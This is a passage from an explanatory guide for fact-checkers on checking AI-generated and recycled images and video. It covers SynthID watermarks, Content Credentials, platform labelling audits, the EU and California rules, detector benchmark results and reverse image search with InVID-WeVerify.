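The watermark checkers are most likely to encounter is Google's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the image version works. It uses two neural networks rather than a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses. The encoder adds a watermark to a finished picture, leaving it nearly identical, and the decoder looks for that watermark. Developers train the networks together while software crops, compresses, recolours or otherwise alters the marked pictures, so they learn signals that survive such changes. The watermark also varies with the picture, which makes it harder to copy from one image to another.

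Because the encoder adds the watermark to finished pictures, one system can mark the output of many generators. The watermark can contain a code, called a payload, for distinguishing pictures from different partners or generators. The decoder gives a separate score for whether any watermark is present.

Gowal and colleagues reject the coin-flip calculation and set the threshold by measurement. They run the decoder on a large set of unmarked pictures and compare each new picture's score with theirs. If *n* is the number of unmarked pictures and *m* of them score at least as high as the new one, the new picture gets the value

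p = (m + 1) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one, p is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. A service that reports a watermark only when p is 0.1% or less will wrongly flag at most one unmarked picture in a thousand on average, as long as the pictures it checks resemble the set used for comparison. A second test compares the score with those of pictures known to carry the watermark. The service can decline to answer when the two tests are inconclusive.

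Some watermark checks end without a clear result. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for its Gemini app, lists two common reasons: the picture is too simple to hold a watermark, or the AI edit was too small. A nearly uniform picture has few places to hide a signal, and Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving such pictures unmarked.

The published results are for SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners. The researchers marked 10,000 photographs, applied 30 kinds of everyday alteration, and fixed the average false-alarm rate at 0.1% for the harshest settings. SynthID-O found 99.98% of the watermarks when the strength of each alteration was random and 99.72% at the harshest settings, where the next best system found 83.37%. Combinations of harsh alterations were the hardest test, and SynthID-O found 98.06% of the watermarks in that test.

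These figures are very good, but they come from Google's test of its own system, which used everyday alterations rather than deliberate attacks on the watermark. They also may not apply to the public detector. Its documents give no accuracy rates, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. According to its FAQ, the detector may very rarely report a watermark in a file that never had one.

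Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a watermark reader would be far more trustworthy than an ordinary detector. If 10 out of 1,000 pictures carried the watermark, roughly ten of the reader's eleven flags would be right, compared with 23% of the flags from the earlier detector with a 2% false-alarm rate.

SynthID's usefulness also depends on which companies use it. OpenAI adopted it on 19 May 2026 for images made through ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its programming interface, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026). It added audio at the end of July. Each company's own checker recognises only the watermarks from its own tools, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. For several months, people therefore had to use Google's tool to check for its images and OpenAI's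 tool to check for its images.

On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it covers content from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Google says it has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, but that total doesn't show what share of the AI pictures on social media have the watermark. Many other companies don't use SynthID, and people who run a generator on their own computer can leave out the marking step.

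The detector may not cover everything a listed partner's tools have produced. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, lists SynthID for images and audio but not for video. Pictures made before a company adopted the watermark don't have it. Users also may not run bulk checks on the public detector with software, so it suits a journalist checking one suspicious post better than a researcher checking 50,000.

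### Content Credentials

Content Credentials can hold a file's whole history, whereas a watermark has room for only a short code. Content Credentials work for photographs as well as AI-generated images and depend on two standard cryptographic tools.

A *hash* is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to make another picture with the same hash. A signer creates a *digital signature* with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An organisation that the checking software trusts issues a certificate identifying the public key's owner.

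Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports the standard. The camera calculates a hash of the picture and writes a record called a *manifest*, which contains the hash and details such as the camera model and the time. It then signs the manifest with its secret key and stores the manifest, signature and certificate in the file.

The photographer crops the picture in an editing program that also supports the standard. Cropping changes the data, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The program writes a second manifest and signs it with its own key. This manifest contains a new hash, an entry for the crop and a reference to the camera's manifest. The file now has an edit history in which each tool's maker vouches for the step made with that tool.

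Software that reads Content Credentials recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the one in the latest manifest. It uses the public key to test the signature, then checks that a trusted organisation issued the certificate and has not withdrawn it. If every check passes, the software displays the file's recorded history.

If somebody adds a shark to the floodwater in a program that doesn't support the standard, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. A check can also fail without any deception, and Google's help page lists several innocent causes, including a bug in the program that wrote the record. Gemini accepts only records that use version 2.2 or later of the standard and come from products on an approved list, so it can reject an accurate record from an older or unlisted tool. It also can't read records stored separately from the file.

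A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since. The signer is usually the company that made the camera or program, so the signature by itself doesn't identify the photographer. If a photo shows a flood, the signature doesn't prove that the flood happened where the caption says or that the people in the photo weren't actors. The flood could even be AI-generated, because a camera that signs its photos will also sign a photo of a screen displaying an AI-generated image.

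A signature is also only as reliable as the device that makes it. Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine an unsigned picture from another camera with a new exposure and sign the result as its own. The cryptography worked as intended and any checking software would have accepted the signature, but the record was false. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked the certificates it had issued. Revocation was the right response, but it also removed the value of signatures on genuine photos from the same cameras.

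Despite these weaknesses, a signed camera record provides positive evidence that a picture is a photograph, which detectors and AI watermarks can't provide. It can also expose recycled footage, for example when a signed date from 2023 contradicts a caption about yesterday's protest.

### What a result means

A watermark or valid record from an AI company is strong evidence that its tool processed the file, though people can sometimes forge watermarks. A missing mark is very weak evidence of anything. Websites offer to remove watermarks, and OpenAI warns in its developers' guide that a picture from one of its own tools can come back as "not detected" because someone removed the metadata, the watermark has degraded, or an older model made it. An undetected picture may also come from another company's tool.

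The FAQ for Google's public detector, which Rijo quotes, says that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI. Google's help page is less accurate. It says that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, Google's AI didn't create or edit the picture, but later says that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations.

Detecting a watermark is much stronger evidence about a picture's origin than failing to detect one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pictures on a feed are AI-generated and the other 900 are photographs. Suppose also that the tool can read a watermark in 30 of the AI-generated pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the photographs. It flags those 30 and about one photograph, so a flagged picture is about 97% likely to be AI-generated. Of the roughly 969 pictures without a flag, 70 are AI-generated, so a negative result lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated only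 from 10% to about 7%.

In practice, some of the 900 photographs will have a watermark too, because people use AI tools to sharpen and brighten genuine pictures. Google's detector labels images "made or edited with Google AI", and Constantin notes that the label doesn't distinguish between the two. An invented explosion and a real one that somebody sharpened can therefore get the same label.

Suppose that people have edited 45 of the 900 photographs with tools that add the watermark. The detector now flags 76 pictures and is wrong about only one of them, but only 30 of the 76, or about 40%, are AI-generated. Anyone who reads "made or edited with AI" as "fake" will be wrong about most of these flagged pictures.

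The location of a watermark sometimes helps show which part of a file was edited. For video and audio, the public detector shows which segments have a watermark, and a mark in three seconds of a two-minute clip suggests an edit or an insertion. But Google cautions on its help page that a mark in one portion of a video doesn't mean that all of that portion has it. Content Credentials can be more specific, because the edit history may list each step and the metadata vocabulary has separate terms for media made entirely by AI and for composites that include AI elements. Without a watermark or Content Credentials, a checker must look for the version from before the edit and compare the two.

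### What platforms keep and what the law requires

These checks work only if the signal is still in the file when someone checks it. Content Credentials are metadata, so an upload or a screenshot can remove them, and OpenAI says it added SynthID partly so that some signal would remain. A platform could instead read the record at upload and label the post for everyone who sees it. Several large platforms have promised to label AI content, and journalists have tested whether they do.

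In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where many people wouldn't look. The test used only one video, so it can't provide a rate for each platform. The same month, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported a larger audit in which its journalists published 516 AI-made posts on several platforms. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

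Both audits are more than a year old and predate OpenAI's adoption of SynthID, so the rates may have changed. Indicator wrote in May 2026 that platforms were still falling short of their promises. Until newer audits show otherwise, a checker shouldn't draw any conclusion from a missing label and should still run the file through a watermark reader.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a form that software can read. *Meta a créé un outil pour détecter les images générées par IA* (2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, though the European Commission had proposed more time for generators already on the market. OpenAI cited the Act when it extended its marking to text in the EU in October 2026.

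California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, takes effect on the same date. It requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they produce and to offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must also let users see the origin data in posted files and may not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must give buyers the option to record such data. The platform duties address the failures that the *Washington Post* and Indicator found, but they can't help with files that had no mark when uploaded.

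## Benchmark results for AI-generated and edited media

Many AI pictures reach a checker with no watermark and no signed record, so the checker has to judge by eye or run a detector. Researchers measure how accurate detectors are with *benchmarks*, which are collections of files whose origin is already known. They run a detector on each file, compare its answer with the known origin and count the errors.

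The results range from almost perfect to no better than guessing, sometimes for the same detector. Much of the difference comes from where the researchers got their files.

### How the files decide the score

The easiest way to build a large test set is to run some generators for the fakes and download an existing collection of genuine files. *Mind the Rift* (2026), which introduces a video detector, uses public collections of both fake and genuine video. Its main set has 70,000 clips from seven text-to-video models, including Pika and CogVideo, and 50,000 genuine clips from a separate source. Half the clips are for training and half for testing, so a detector is tested only on generators it was trained on. A high score therefore shows only that it can recognise clips from those seven models, which are older than the generators people now use.

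A detector can also score well by learning an accidental difference between the fakes and the genuine files, as the one trained on cats and dogs did. *RobustSora* (2025), a video benchmark, includes 1,070 clips from OpenAI's Sora 2 that have visible watermarks. A detector could get all of them right by learning to spot the watermark, but it would then miss any clip with the watermark cropped out.

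*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition dataset designed to remove such shortcuts. The organisers took genuine pictures from three large web collections, had a model describe each one, and turned the descriptions into prompts for 42 generators, so that the genuine and generated images showed similar scenes. They also matched the image sizes, shapes and JPEG quality of the two groups. The dataset has 108,750 genuine and 185,750 generated images. The generated training images came from 20 open-source generators, while the organisers kept most of the strongest generators, including Google's Nano Banana, for validation and testing. They applied one to five random distortions, such as blur, noise or compression, to half of the test images.

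The challenge ranked entries by *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ordering gives 100%. Calculating AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold score for calling a file fake.

The winning team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, had an AUC of 99.7% on undistorted images and 97.2% on distorted ones. Most other entries dropped more on distorted images. The ninth-place team had an AUC of 99.5% on undistorted images but only 83.4% on distorted ones.

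Even the winner's small drop may matter more than it appears to. If the scores of fake and genuine images both follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold set to wrongly flag 2% of genuine images would catch about 97% of the fakes at an AUC of 99.7%, but only about 74% at an AUC of 97.2%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these figures indicate only the rough size of the effect.

The challenge also left out much of what checkers see, including edited photographs, because every fake was generated from a text prompt. The organisers held back the newest generators, but entrants could add their own training images, and the winners added pictures from several commercial generators, including a version of Nano Banana. Their result is good evidence that a detector can still work on degraded pictures when its makers know roughly what kinds of generator to expect.

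### Fakes that people have posted

Researchers can instead collect fakes that have already circulated. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, an early attempt by Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), has 1,975 images and 45 hours of video from 2024. Most came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection site popular with journalists, and the rest from posts that X's users had flagged. NPR, the detector that looks for traces of enlargement, had an AUC of 98% on the test sets its developers used and 53% on these images. The best commercial product classified 82% of the images and 78% of the videos correctly. Generators and detectors have changed too much since then for these figures to apply to current tools, but newer benchmarks show the same kind of drop in performance.

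*WildAIGC-Bench*, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released in October, is the most thorough of the newer benchmarks for still images. Two of the researchers were on the team that won the NTIRE challenge. They started from events and claims rather than from generators. AI models ran scheduled searches of news sites, fact checks and social posts for pictures that somebody had exposed as fabricated. Human reviewers then included a picture only if they found evidence about that particular image, such as an admission by its creator, the original photograph or a published investigation. A false caption was not enough, and the team did not use any detector to choose the images.

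The benchmark has 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Yu and colleagues tested 24 configurations of three kinds. Ten were *visual detectors*, trained networks that return only a score. Six were *forensic specialists*, multimodal models that their makers adapted to spot fakes. The other eight were general multimodal models, which received each image with a request for a verdict and a short reason. None of the models received source links or any other description of the case.

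| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 10 visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Mean of 6 forensic specialists | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| Mean of 8 general models | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (general) | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |
| Kimi-K3 (general) | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (general) | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% |
| UniGenDet (specialist) | 45.0% | 9.6% | 67.7% |
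| FakeVLM (specialist) | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% |
| B-Free (visual) | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
| PE-518 (visual) | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% |

The general models did best, although they weren't built to detect fakes. Gemini wrongly flagged 10 of the 638 photographs but missed 240 of the 600 fakes. FakeVLM caught more fakes than Gemini, but it also flagged half the photographs, which would make it nearly useless in practice. Gemini's small lead over Kimi could be due to chance, since their 95% intervals overlap. Its lead over every visual detector is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance.

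Yu and colleagues built their own detector, PE-518, by training a strong general-purpose vision network on three public sets of real and fake images. Its balanced accuracy averaged 95.0% across eight other benchmarks, but on this one it was 60.6%. Almost all of the loss came from missed fakes, as recall fell from an average of 92.7% to 22.8% while the false-alarm rate stayed below 3%. Lowering the threshold for calling an image fake would not help much, because PE-518 barely scored the fakes higher than the photographs, and its AUC fell from 98.6% to 56.6%.

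On *WildAIGC-Bench*, the other nine visual detectors and all six specialists also scored 5 to 36 points below their own averages on the other eight benchmarks. Several of those eight also contain pictures from social media, so coming from a platform cannot fully explain the lower scores. But their makers often found AI images through accounts and communities that openly share them. People who post there are showing what a generator can do, whereas the pictures in *WildAIGC-Bench* mostly had to pass as photographs. PE-518 had a further advantage on one of the eight, WildRF, because it had trained on one part of that collection. It scored 99.4% on another part.

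The researchers didn't run the general models on the eight older benchmarks, so it's unclear whether those models would show a similar gap.

Running several tools would not have solved the problem. For 222 of the 600 fakes (37%), at least three-quarters of the 24 configurations gave the result "real", and eight fakes got past all 24. The tools did miss different fakes. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 that every visual detector missed, and B-Free caught 79 that Gemini missed. But when Yu and colleagues paired each visual detector with each general model and counted a picture as fake if either one flagged it, the median gain in recall was 9.4 percentage points and the median rise in the false alarm rate was 9.0 points. On 1,000 images of which 100 are fake, changes of that size would mean catching about nine more fakes and wrongly flagging 81 more photographs.

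### Cropped posts and small edits

Yu and colleagues found 126 of the 600 fakes inside a post or collage, with text and buttons around the picture. They tested each of these twice, first as found and then cropped to the picture alone. (The balanced accuracies above use the cropped versions.) Cropping raised the visual detectors' mean recall by 5.0 percentage points but lowered the general models' by 12.8. GPT-5.6-sol's recall fell the most, from 61.9% to 34.1%.

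Visual detectors usually shrink or trim a file to a fixed size before analysing it, so a caption leaves less room for the picture. PE-518 found 13 of the 126 fakes in the full posts, 16 when the researchers blurred everything around the picture, and 18 when they cropped to the picture. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the surrounding clutter and the picture's reduced size both make detection somewhat worse.

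The general models had been using captions and watermarks in the posts to reach their verdicts. In one example, GPT rejected a picture of a train because of a Sora watermark, then accepted the cropped version as plausible news footage. In another, it questioned whether two cricketers had appeared together at the final named in the caption, but accepted the same pictures without the caption. The models' mean recall fell by 44.8 points on the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and text about the claim, and rose by 1.1 points on the 35 where it removed neither.

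It is fairly safe for a checker to give a visual detector only the picture. The results also seem to favor giving a chatbot the whole post, but they don't show how this affects genuine photographs, because all 638 in the benchmark are bare files with no post around them. A model that is more likely to label an image fake when the caption is dubious will catch more fakes, but it may also start to reject genuine photographs that somebody has miscaptioned. This comparison cannot show how often that happens.

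Small edits were harder still to detect. Yu and colleagues found the original photographs for 20 of the fakes. In one pair, which shows a storefront, the edit removed two parked vehicles and left the rest of the scene almost unchanged. According to the Chinese outlet Dazhong News, somebody had submitted the edited version as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 configurations both accepted the original and flagged the edited version.

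Results on the other pairs were little better. On 17 of the 20 pairs, most configurations accepted both the original and the edit. Gemini judged both pictures correctly in eight pairs, more than any other model, while PE-518 did so in none. B-Free scored the edit higher than the original in 13 pairs but got only four pairs right, because its threshold rarely fell between the two scores. PE-518 scored the edit higher in nine pairs, about what chance would produce.

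In most such edits, the camera recorded nearly every pixel, so a detector that judges the whole picture is mostly analyzing a real photograph. Chandra and colleagues found a similar weakness in video. Even after they retrained detectors on part of their collection, accuracy was about 35% lower on clips with alterations outside the face than on other clips. A "probably real" result is therefore least reliable when the question is whether a detail such as a parked car, a shop sign or a badge on a uniform is real.

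### The test on images from X

Chrysidis and colleagues ran a larger test with images from CONVEX, their collection of posts that X users had written notes about. They took all 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that they had labelled as AI-generated. For the genuine group, they used the same number of miscaptioned images from those years. Because the groups are equal in size, accuracy here equals balanced accuracy.

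| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI (detector) | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% |
| RINE (detector) | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| B-Free (detector) | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general model) | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general model) | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5-mini (general model) | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |

As in *WildAIGC-Bench*, the general models did better than most of the specialised detectors. Detectors also missed more of the newer AI images. RINE caught 74.7% of those from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025, by which time its overall accuracy was 54%. Over the same period, B-Free's recall fell from 70.7% to 41.7% and Gemma's from 82.2% to 62.2%. False-alarm rates changed little, so the loss of accuracy came mainly from failures to recognise the output of newer generators.

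A second possible reason applies to the general models. Chrysidis and colleagues note that some of the test images may have been in the models' training data, and an image from 2023 has had more time to end up there than one from late 2025. Gemma's performance may therefore have declined partly because its training data included fewer of the newer test images.

### Why the false-alarm rates disagree

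Every tool in the test on images from X wrongly flagged 15% to 31% of the genuine images. Five of the 24 configurations tested on *WildAIGC-Bench* wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of its photographs.

The general models tested in *WildAIGC-Bench* are newer than those in the other study, which probably explains some of the gap between GPT-5-mini's 15.1% and GPT-5.6-sol's 1.7%. It cannot explain the gap in B-Free's results, because both teams tested B-Free, with equivalent thresholds. It flagged 27.8% of the genuine images from X and 3.1% of the photographs in *WildAIGC-Bench*.

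Wrong labels are another possible explanation. Chrysidis and colleagues checked 100 of their miscaptioned images by hand and agreed with 92 of the labels. If 8% of all the miscaptioned images were fakes and B-Free flagged every one, it would still have flagged more than 20% of the genuine images. With a sample of 100, the true share of wrong labels could be nearer 15%, but that would still leave a false-alarm rate of about 15%. Label errors account for some of the difference but probably not most of it, unless the hand check also missed many fakes.

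Of the 638 photographs in *WildAIGC-Bench*, 565 came from five news organisations' websites, and these are mostly clean press pictures with a credited source. Misleading posts on X are more likely to contain screenshots, collages, blurry old frames and pictures with arrows or text on them. Somebody may also have sharpened a genuine photograph with an AI tool before posting it, in which case flagging it is arguably correct.

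X's processing seems to be a smaller factor. SynthWildX, one of the eight older benchmarks, also uses images from X, and B-Free wrongly flagged 7.3% of its genuine ones. This is about twice B-Free's rate on the press photographs but only a quarter of its rate on the miscaptioned images. Posting the press photographs on X, downloading them and rerunning the detectors would isolate this effect better.

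In a set of 1,000 images, 100 of them fake, B-Free would flag 36 fakes and 28 genuine images at its *WildAIGC-Bench* rates, so 56% of its flags would be right. At its CONVEX rates, it would flag 53 fakes and 250 genuine images, and only 17% of its flags would be right. Someone who checks suspicious posts should expect results closer to the CONVEX ones. Gemini's false-alarm rate of 1.6% was measured on press photographs, and it may well be higher on the pictures people argue about on X.

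### Video

The strongest recent evidence on video comes from *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026). Its benchmark, RA-Bench, starts from 1,830 genuine clips of wars, disasters and other public events. The researchers gave the first frame and a written description of each clip to nine generators, including Seedance 2.0, Kling, Runway and Hailuo, just as a person might turn a real photograph of a flood into a false video of it. Some companies' safety filters refused some requests, which left 16,056 generated clips. The researchers removed the sound and saved every clip, genuine or generated, with the same type of compression.

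Seven conventional detectors did about as well as guessing on RA-Bench. Their average AUC was between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator, whereas their AUCs on earlier public tests had been between 68% and 99%. When Liang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the genuine clips, the detectors caught an average of 3% to 8% of the generated ones, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

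Among ten general multimodal models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a balanced accuracy of about 63%. It reached 74.5% on clips from LTX, an open-source generator, but only 54.3% on clips from Seedance 2.0. It detected a little over 50% of the fakes overall, which, given its 63% balanced accuracy, implies that it also flagged about a quarter of the genuine clips. GPT-5.5 classified nearly every clip as real and detected fewer than 5% of the fakes.

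For some of the smaller models, the verdict depended more on the wording of the request than on the clip. Qwen3.5-4B flagged 85% of the generated clips when asked for a simple verdict, but 5.5% when asked for a more detailed diagnosis. Gemini's recall changed by less than three points. A journalist who asks a chatbot about a clip could repeat the question in different words and give little weight to a verdict that changes.

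Models adapted for detecting AI video looked better at first. One version of Skyra, which receives 16 frames with the time of each, had a balanced accuracy of 68.5%. On videos from one generator, Wan2.2, it caught 33.8% of the fakes when their length varied, but 96.4% when Liang and colleagues made new clips that were all about five seconds long. When they replaced the times with frame numbers without changing the images, Skyra's balanced accuracy fell to 54.4% and the effect of the five-second length almost disappeared. In the data Skyra's developers had released, a length of exactly five seconds was correlated with the real-or-fake label, so the model had probably learned to judge clips partly by their timestamps.

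The results also depend on how a fake is made. For clips generated with Wan2.2, the adapted models detected an average of 70.5% of those made from text alone, 42.7% of those that started from a real frame, and 28.3% of those with a real frame at each end. Tests that use only text prompts, as many older ones do, therefore overstate how well such models detect fakes that start from a genuine photograph.

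Fake clips become even harder to detect after they are shared. For a smaller set based on 150 genuine clips, the researchers simulated reposting by compressing each video again, halving its width and height, reducing it to eight frames a second and adding an invented news badge in the corner. The adapted models' mean recall fell from 46.0% to 1.4% because they labelled almost every clip real, whether it was fake or genuine. Compression alone cut recall to 29.9%, and adding the badge to a compressed clip cut it to 14.0%, although the badge has no bearing on whether the footage is real.

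This was a simulation, and actual platforms may degrade video less. RA-Bench tests only silent clips of a few seconds each, so it doesn't cover voices or longer videos in which one scene is false. General models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro may also do better. But "no sign of AI" from a video detector should count as almost no evidence that a clip is real until somebody tests these newer models on clips from current generators.

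### From a benchmark to a feed

Gemini flagged 370 images in *WildAIGC-Bench* as fake, and 360 of them (97%) were. But nearly half the images in the benchmark were fakes. If only one in a hundred were fake, the same error rates would make only about 28% of its flags right. Nobody has reliably measured what share of the pictures people bring to a checker are fake. That share must vary, from low on an ordinary day to much higher in the first hours after an explosion.

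Benchmarks also include only fakes that somebody exposed. Fact-checkers had written about many of the fakes in *WildAIGC-Bench*, and 131 of the 600 come from a single site, Lead Stories. As with CONVEX, the collection leaves out fakes that fooled everybody and fakes too clumsy for fact-checkers to bother with. Leaving out the first kind makes the measured recall too high, leaving out the second makes it too low, and the benchmark results aren't enough to determine which effect is larger.

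Famous fakes are also difficult to use in tests of general models, because the web text and images used to train these models may include them. One picture in *WildAIGC-Bench* shows the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi classified it as fake on the grounds that the sign had survived the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, while GPT classified it as real, citing convincing smoke and light. A good fact-checker would reason as Kimi did, but this approach works only because the fires were already in the past. Kimi's training data may also have included an article debunking the picture, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure may have influenced their results. On the night of a fire, a model without access to current news would have no reports that the sign had survived or that the picture was fake. A fairer test for breaking news would use only images that appeared after a model's training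 ended.

For the benchmark, Yu and colleagues told the general models to choose "real" or "fake" even when the evidence was inconclusive. A human checker can leave the question open and look for the original, or investigate the reason a model gives. But a fluent reason, such as GPT's remarks about the light on the Hollywood hills, can also mislead the checker into ending the search.

When Liang and colleagues asked 20 reviewers to judge the clips in RA-Bench by eye, the reviewers recognised 60% of the generated clips and called 23% of the genuine ones generated. They recognised only 41% of the clips made with Seedance 2.0. For 633 generated clips, all five people who saw the clip believed it was real. Gemini caught 34% of those clips, compared with 50% of a similar mix from the whole benchmark, so it was weaker where a second opinion would have been most useful. The reviewers did not see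 any tool's verdict, so the experiment can't show whether Gemini's answer would have corrected their mistakes or led them to abandon correct suspicions.

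## Finding the original of recycled and miscaptioned footage

Detectors can't help with a genuine photograph under a false caption, which was the most common kind of misleading post in CONVEX. The checker has to find out where the picture came from, and the quickest way is usually to look for an earlier copy.

### How reverse image search works

A search engine first reduces each picture to a short description, because it can't compare a picture pixel by pixel with billions of others. One kind of description is a *fingerprint*, or perceptual hash, which, unlike the hash in a Content Credential, should stay almost the same when somebody resizes or recompresses the picture.

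A simple perceptual hash shrinks the picture to a grey grid of nine columns and eight rows. The software writes a 1 for each cell that is darker than its right-hand neighbour and a 0 for each that isn't, which gives 64 bits. If five neighbouring cells in a row have brightness 10, 40, 30, 80 and 90, the four comparisons give 1, 0, 1, 1. Brightening the whole picture by 20 levels leaves all four unchanged, and mild compression rarely alters one.

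The engine then counts the bits that differ between two fingerprints. If it counts a difference of up to 10 bits out of 64 as a match, two unrelated pictures will match about once in 100 million comparisons, provided the bits are random and independent. Searching an index of ten billion pictures would then produce about 100 false matches, so an engine of that size needs longer fingerprints or a second, closer comparison.

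The other kind of description is a *vector*, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from the picture, much like the features in a trained detector. Similar pictures get vectors that point in similar directions. Software often measures this similarity with the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For example, the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0.

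Vector search matches cropped or recoloured copies better than simple fingerprints do, but it also returns different pictures of similar scenes. A search for a flooded street may return other flooded streets, so the checker has to confirm that a result shows the same moment, with the same people in the same positions. Large engines also tend to sort vectors into groups and search only the nearest groups to save time, so they can miss a copy that is in the index.

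### From a video link to search results

Reverse image search works on still pictures, so someone checking a video first needs to extract frames from it. Software can compare neighbouring frames, split the clip where the picture changes sharply, and keep one or more stills, called *keyframes*, from each part. A handful of keyframes can represent a 30-second clip, which may have 900 frames.

A free browser plugin called InVID-WeVerify helps find the originals of recycled and miscaptioned footage. The news agency AFP has developed it with European research partners since 2017, and its Chrome Web Store page, *Fake news debunker InVID WeVerify VeraAI*, lists an update from April 2026.

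Suppose somebody posts a clip of a burning warehouse and says it happened last night. The checker pastes the link into the plugin's Keyframes tab or uploads the file. If the clip is embedded in a news page, the plugin's menu can first find the video's address. The plugin then splits the clip and displays the keyframes. According to InVID, the project that built the first version, a button produces more keyframes if the first set leaves out a useful moment.

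The checker picks a frame with something distinctive in it, such as the front of the building rather than smoke, and right-clicks to choose a search engine. Amnesty International's *How to* guide lists Google, Yandex, TinEye, Bing and Baidu, among others. It is worth trying several, because they index different pages. The checker then opens the results and looks for the same fire on a page dated before last night. (An AI-written summary above the results can be wrong, so it is no substitute for opening the pages.)

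For YouTube clips, a faster method is to have the plugin search for the four thumbnails that YouTube supplies with a video, though these may miss the important scene. The plugin can also search published fact checks and a Database of Known Fakes, in case someone has already checked the video.

### What an earlier copy proves

A picture that was online before an event happened can't show that event, so one reliably dated earlier copy is enough to disprove the caption.

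The date a search engine shows for a photograph may be the original date of the article containing it, because a website can add a new photograph to an old article. A platform's own timestamp or an archived copy of the page is better evidence of when the photograph appeared online. When the dates are only hours apart, the checker also has to convert them to the same time zone.

Finding no earlier copy doesn't prove that a picture is new. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) used 624 pictures from published fact checks, mostly from India and East Africa. All had circulated with false captions, but for 172 of them (28%), reverse image search returned no web pages to use as evidence.

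If 50 of 100 suspicious pictures are recycled and a search finds older copies of 30 of them, the remaining 70 pictures still include 20 recycled ones. A search that finds no older copy therefore lowers the chance that a picture is recycled only from 50% to 29%.

The earliest copy a search finds may not be the original. It shows only that the picture existed by that date. If that copy is from March 2024, somebody may have taken the picture that week or in 2019.

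Finding an earlier copy doesn't help if the caption has the right date but the wrong place. The checker then needs a source for where the picture was taken, preferably the photographer or the agency that first published it. Ten pages that agree may all have copied the same mistake. *SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026), a paper on software that checks captions, therefore treats pages that repeat one source as a single piece of evidence.

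### Copies that a search misses

Mirroring a picture can stop a simple fingerprint from matching the original. In the earlier example, mirroring reverses the five cells to 90, 80, 30, 40 and 10, and the comparisons give 0, 0, 1, 0 instead of 1, 0, 1, 1. Half the bits differ, as many as one would expect between unrelated pictures. Backwards lettering is an obvious clue that a picture has been mirrored, but many scenes have no lettering. The plugin can flip a picture, so trying both versions takes a few seconds.

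Cropping changes what falls into each cell of the grid and removes details that a vector might have captured. The checker can't restore the missing part, but can often improve the search by cutting away any added borders, captions or stickers and searching for the most distinctive part that remains.

People also film a screen with a phone and post the result. The copy may be tilted, with the edge of the screen in view and stripes across the picture. Cropping to the inner picture and straightening it makes the search more likely to succeed. Trying several keyframes also helps, because glare may spoil some of them.

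None of this helps if the earlier copy isn't in the search engine's index. Search engines can't reach private groups or messages, or the many posts that require a login, and they may not yet have indexed a clip uploaded ten minutes ago. For a video, they may have indexed only the preview image. The checker can instead search the platform by keyword, preferably in the local language. The plugin has a form for searching X within a time range, down to the minute, which can help find the first people who posted about an event.

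### The crowd image

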